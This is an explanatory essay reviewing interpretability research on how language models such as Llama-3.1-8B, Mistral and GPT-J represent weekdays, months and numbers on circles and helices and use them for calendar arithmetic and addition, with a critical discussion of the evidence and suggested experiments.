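Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and we want the model to treat Monday as Friday. The researchers reduced the activation at "Monday" to its five leading principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced in order. They then set the activation's two circle coordinates to Friday's point and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, because other traces of Monday might have kept the answer at Wednesday. If the model now answers "Sunday", the two coordinates were enough to convey the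 day to the later layers.

To measure the effect, they compared the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of the old and new answers. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was higher by 2.58 on average for the weekday questions, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the old one. In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month, and usually more than replacing only the five leading components. The results were clearer for weekdays than for months. The effect dropped off at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

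The fitted circle is weaker evidence for weekdays than it looks. Seven points span at most six dimensions once their average is subtracted, so a linear map from five dimensions could come close to placing the days around a circle in any order. The baselines did not include a circle with the days shuffled. A second experiment partly addresses this by using the weekday plane that a sparse autoencoder had found without any calendar labels. Writing to the circle in that plane at layer 8 gave the new answer a lead of 2.01. Writing to the same plane at layer 6 gave a lead of 2.32, whereas the circle fitted to layer 8 had practically no effect there.

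Engels and colleagues also moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to 2,100 positions inside, on and outside the circle. The model's answers indicated that it determines the day from the angle.

These results show that the model uses the circle to identify the day in the prompt, but not that it adds by rotating. A model could use the circle only to recognise Friday and then look up "Friday plus two" in a memorised table. Such a model would respond to these interventions in the same way, since each slice of the circle would stand for one day.

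### Adding numbers on a helix

To distinguish rotation from a lookup, researchers have to follow the calculation beyond the input word. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

They first tested whether their helix, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, contains what the model needs to know about an input. For example, they could run GPT-J on 14 + 25, replace the activation at "14" with the helix's value for 37, and measure how much the logit of 62 rises. They averaged over 100 pairs of sums and took the best layer for each kind of replacement:

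| Replacement for the first number | Rise in the logit of the new answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight axis | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

With nine terms, the helix preserves more of what the model needs for addition than the nine directions in which the activations vary most. Most of its effect comes from the circles. Removing the helix from the activation hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

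The helix did almost as well for subtracting 23, but it was a poorer substitute in some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, the principal components by 6.65, and the full activation by 7.86. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation of numbers may contain structure that the helix does not capture.

They then traced how GPT-J gets from the inputs to the answer. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum was a better substitute for the last token's activation than 27 principal components. The model still answered 80 per cent of the prompts correctly when the researchers kept 1 per cent of its neurons and replaced the others with averages.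 Formulas based on the helices predicted the inputs to the remaining neurons well enough to preserve about three quarters of that performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, the rotation method found in small networks trained on modular addition. The evidence for rotation is indirect. The models represent both inputs and their sum as helices, but a model that stores every number on a helix would do this however it added. The pizza algorithm, for example, starts from the same circular inputs but combines them differently. The researchers acknowledge that they could not isolate the trigonometric step in GPT-J. They also found that the sum's helix had less influence on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. They suspect the cause is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals.

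### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". If the model moved around a ring of months, going from November to March would be no harder than going from January to May. Llama answered every question correctly when the month's number and the number of months to add came to 12 or less, but only 68 per cent when they came to between 13 and 24, and 31 per cent for larger totals. It therefore seems not to treat the year as a ring. These errors are weak evidence on their own, because they may depend on the wording. On Engels and colleagues' version of the task, the closely related Llama 3 8B correctly answered at least 77 of the 78 questions that pass December.

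To find where the calculation happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one variable, such as the starting month. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If the columns of a matrix *R* are *k* perpendicular directions, the method replaces the first prompt's activation *h* with

$$h + R\,(R^\top h' - R^\top h),$$

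where *h*′ is the activation from the second prompt. Training adjusts *R* until the model answers as if only the starting month had changed. In this example it should answer "December", two months after October. The researchers trained each set of directions on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others.

The calculation takes place at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping eight of the activation's 4,096 dimensions changed the starting month as intended in 93.4 per cent of tests. Swapping another eight changed the number of months to add in 97.5 per cent. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping a new set of eight dimensions changed the answer as intended in 85.2 per cent of tests. The MLP in layer 18 therefore appears to combine the two inputs. It plays the same role for weekdays,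 hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition.

The search is trained to produce the desired answer, so its success is less surprising than success with directions chosen in advance would be. The next experiment was a stricter test because it moved activations between addition prompts and month prompts, which the search had handled separately. After the model processed "6+8=", Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant part of its activation to a month prompt. They expected "February", because 14 is two more than 12 and February is the second month. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answered month questions correctly.

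They also transferred activations in the other direction. An activation from "six months after August" caused addition prompts to produce 14. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March, but an activation from the first made an addition prompt produce 3, and one from the second made it produce 15. This is hard to explain if the model adds on a ring of twelve months, where 3 and 15 are the same point.

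The transfer produced the expected sum in more than 60 per cent of cases and never caused the model to name a month. Among prompts that the model had answered wrongly, 63 per cent of the transfers still produced the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had computed 30 but failed to turn it into June.

The figure of more than 60 per cent includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers found that the model represents sums on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle, and the model needs another way to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that it doesn't represent hundreds when it processes months, because the sums are always small.

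### Twenty-eight neurons

According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, the model solves a small sum on each circle at the same time. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. Those remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the circles with longer periods narrow these to 14.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform much of this computation, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. They chose neurons whose output lies largely in the directions that represent the sum in ordinary addition, using a cut-off set by eye. The same cut-off selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

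Each neuron computes two signals, both weighted sums of the activation, then passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. In one neuron, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. For 15:00 plus six hours, both signals are strong, and the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Several neurons with the same period each add a vector to the residual stream, and together these vectors point to the sum's position on the circle with that period.

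The angle-addition formulas also multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other, so gated neurons could plausibly perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. GPT-J has no gates, so it must combine its inputs differently.

The researchers tested the neurons' importance by setting the neurons' activity to zero and, in a separate experiment, silencing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the three cyclic tasks, it covers questions that add up to one full cycle.

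| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active in that MLP | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons can stand in for nearly the whole MLP on month questions. Without these neurons, the model still answers 37 per cent of the questions correctly, more than four times the rate expected from guessing. Other parts of the network must therefore contribute, perhaps by recalling familiar answers such as the month after June.

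Removing two neurons that respond to odd and even sums shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours. A model that adds 6 and 8 partly by tracking whether the sum is odd or even should make that mistake, since it loses one of the signals that separate 14 from 13 and 15. The effect is harder to explain if the model rotates around a ring of months.

The researchers also tried to control the sum through the circles alone. They trained probes on addition prompts to read the sum's position on each circle, then used them to change that position in month prompts. For example, the sum for "Four months after March" is 7, so moving every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Success also varied by prompt; they could steer "Seven months after January" to most of the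 twelve months, but "Three months after January" to few of them.

Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering", but a footnote to the same post calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because the circles were enlarged. The transfers between prompts are better evidence because they used activations at their natural strength. They show that month questions and addition share a representation of the sum at layer 18. But they moved up to 24 dimensions at once when months were involved, so they do not show how much of the sum lies on the circles.

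Weekdays fit the account least well. In the transfers, Monday behaved like 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Removing the 28 neurons more than halved accuracy on weekdays, so they matter there, but the evidence that Llama computes a particular number for each day is weaker than for months.

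### Rereading the weekday experiment

Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the starting month or weekday throughout the network. At the last token, where the model adds, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the MLP that combines the inputs. They looked only in the five leading principal components, so they could have missed a faint circle. A stronger argument against addition on the month circle is that the model represents 3 and 15 differently at layer 18, although they would share a position on a circle of twelve months.

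These findings are compatible with Engels and colleagues' measurements, because their interventions changed the input word, before the model had copied its meaning to the last token. Later layers can get the month, say August, from the ring and convert it to 8. But we can no longer conclude that the model uses the ring to add. At least in Llama-3.1-8B, it adds with the circles that represent numbers.

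Turning August into 8 takes more than a linear readout of the ring. Any weighted sum of the ring's two coordinates rises and falls once over the twelve months, so it cannot separate even months from odd ones, a distinction the addition neurons require. Yet Llama 3 8B could still use the new month after Engels and colleagues averaged out everything except the ring. If it adds in the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, its layers must convert the angle to the month's number nonlinearly. That conversion could work with any arrangement of twelve distinct points, so this use of the ring doesn't obviously explain why the months are in calendar order.

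Someone could check this by moving August to another position on the ring in Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the sum at layer 18. If the account is right, moving August to March's position should change the sum for "six months after August" from 14 to 9.

### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. A circle of twelve months would be most useful in this step, because 14 and 2 are the same point on it. A ring also appears at the last token in about the right layers for this conversion, so the model could still use the month ring after the addition.

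Llama's errors count against this possibility. If it used a ring to convert numbers to months, 14, 26 and 38 would be equally easy, but it does worse with each additional 12 months. It may have learned separately that 13 means January and 14 means February, with less training on larger numbers. In that case, the late ring might exist only because the model is preparing to choose among month names that are themselves arranged in a ring.

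Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may not share the mechanism. Mistral 7B could use its month ring for addition even if Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. The ring might also matter for calendar questions other than forward addition.

### Use as evidence of origin

If the month ring comes from a task, that task must involve a calculation that benefits from calendar order. Adding months was the obvious candidate, but Llama-3.1-8B does it without using the ring, which makes the task explanation less plausible for this model. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because all the experiments used a fully trained model. Llama could have used the ring to add months early in training and later switched to the method it had learned for numbers. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on copies of a model saved during training.

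The number circles show more directly that a model can use a feature for a task that did not create it, so a feature's use is weak evidence of its origin. Llama uses circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 to answer questions about months, but the calendar has no cycle of five or ten months. The circles must therefore have come from numbers. Goodfire suggests that models reuse the same machinery because they have a limited number of parameters for learning new abilities, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Ordinary addition might likewise use number circles that first formed from word statistics.

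Learning to add could still have strengthened those circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark report preliminary evidence that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added along the helix's straight axis, because that part of its representation is noisy. If so, keeping the circles and making them more precise would reduce the model's errors, so training could have done both, wherever the circles came from.

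Fu and colleagues tested whether what a model learns about numbers from text helps it learn addition later. They took two of their transformers, one trained on the original web text and the other on text in which they had redrawn every number at random. They trained both on sums of numbers with up to six digits and, separately, up to nine digits, checking their progress on 5,000 other sums. In both cases, the model trained on the original text learned much faster. Of the two, only this model had readable residues, and they suggest that such residues may help with later tasks.

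The comparison cannot isolate the residues, because redrawing the numbers also removes nearly everything else a model could learn about them. For example, large numbers appear in different contexts from small ones in ordinary text, and knowing a number's size helps with long addition. To decide whether 482 + 631 carries into the next group of three digits, a model must judge whether the sum exceeds 999, and the last digits hardly help with that.

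A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of the model trained on the original text. Researchers would erase the readable residues from the embeddings of one copy and an equal number of unrelated directions from the other, then train both to add. If the first copy learned more slowly, that would suggest the residues probably help a model learn to add. But web text contains far fewer sums than the addition training would, so the benefit during the original training might have been too small to create the residues.
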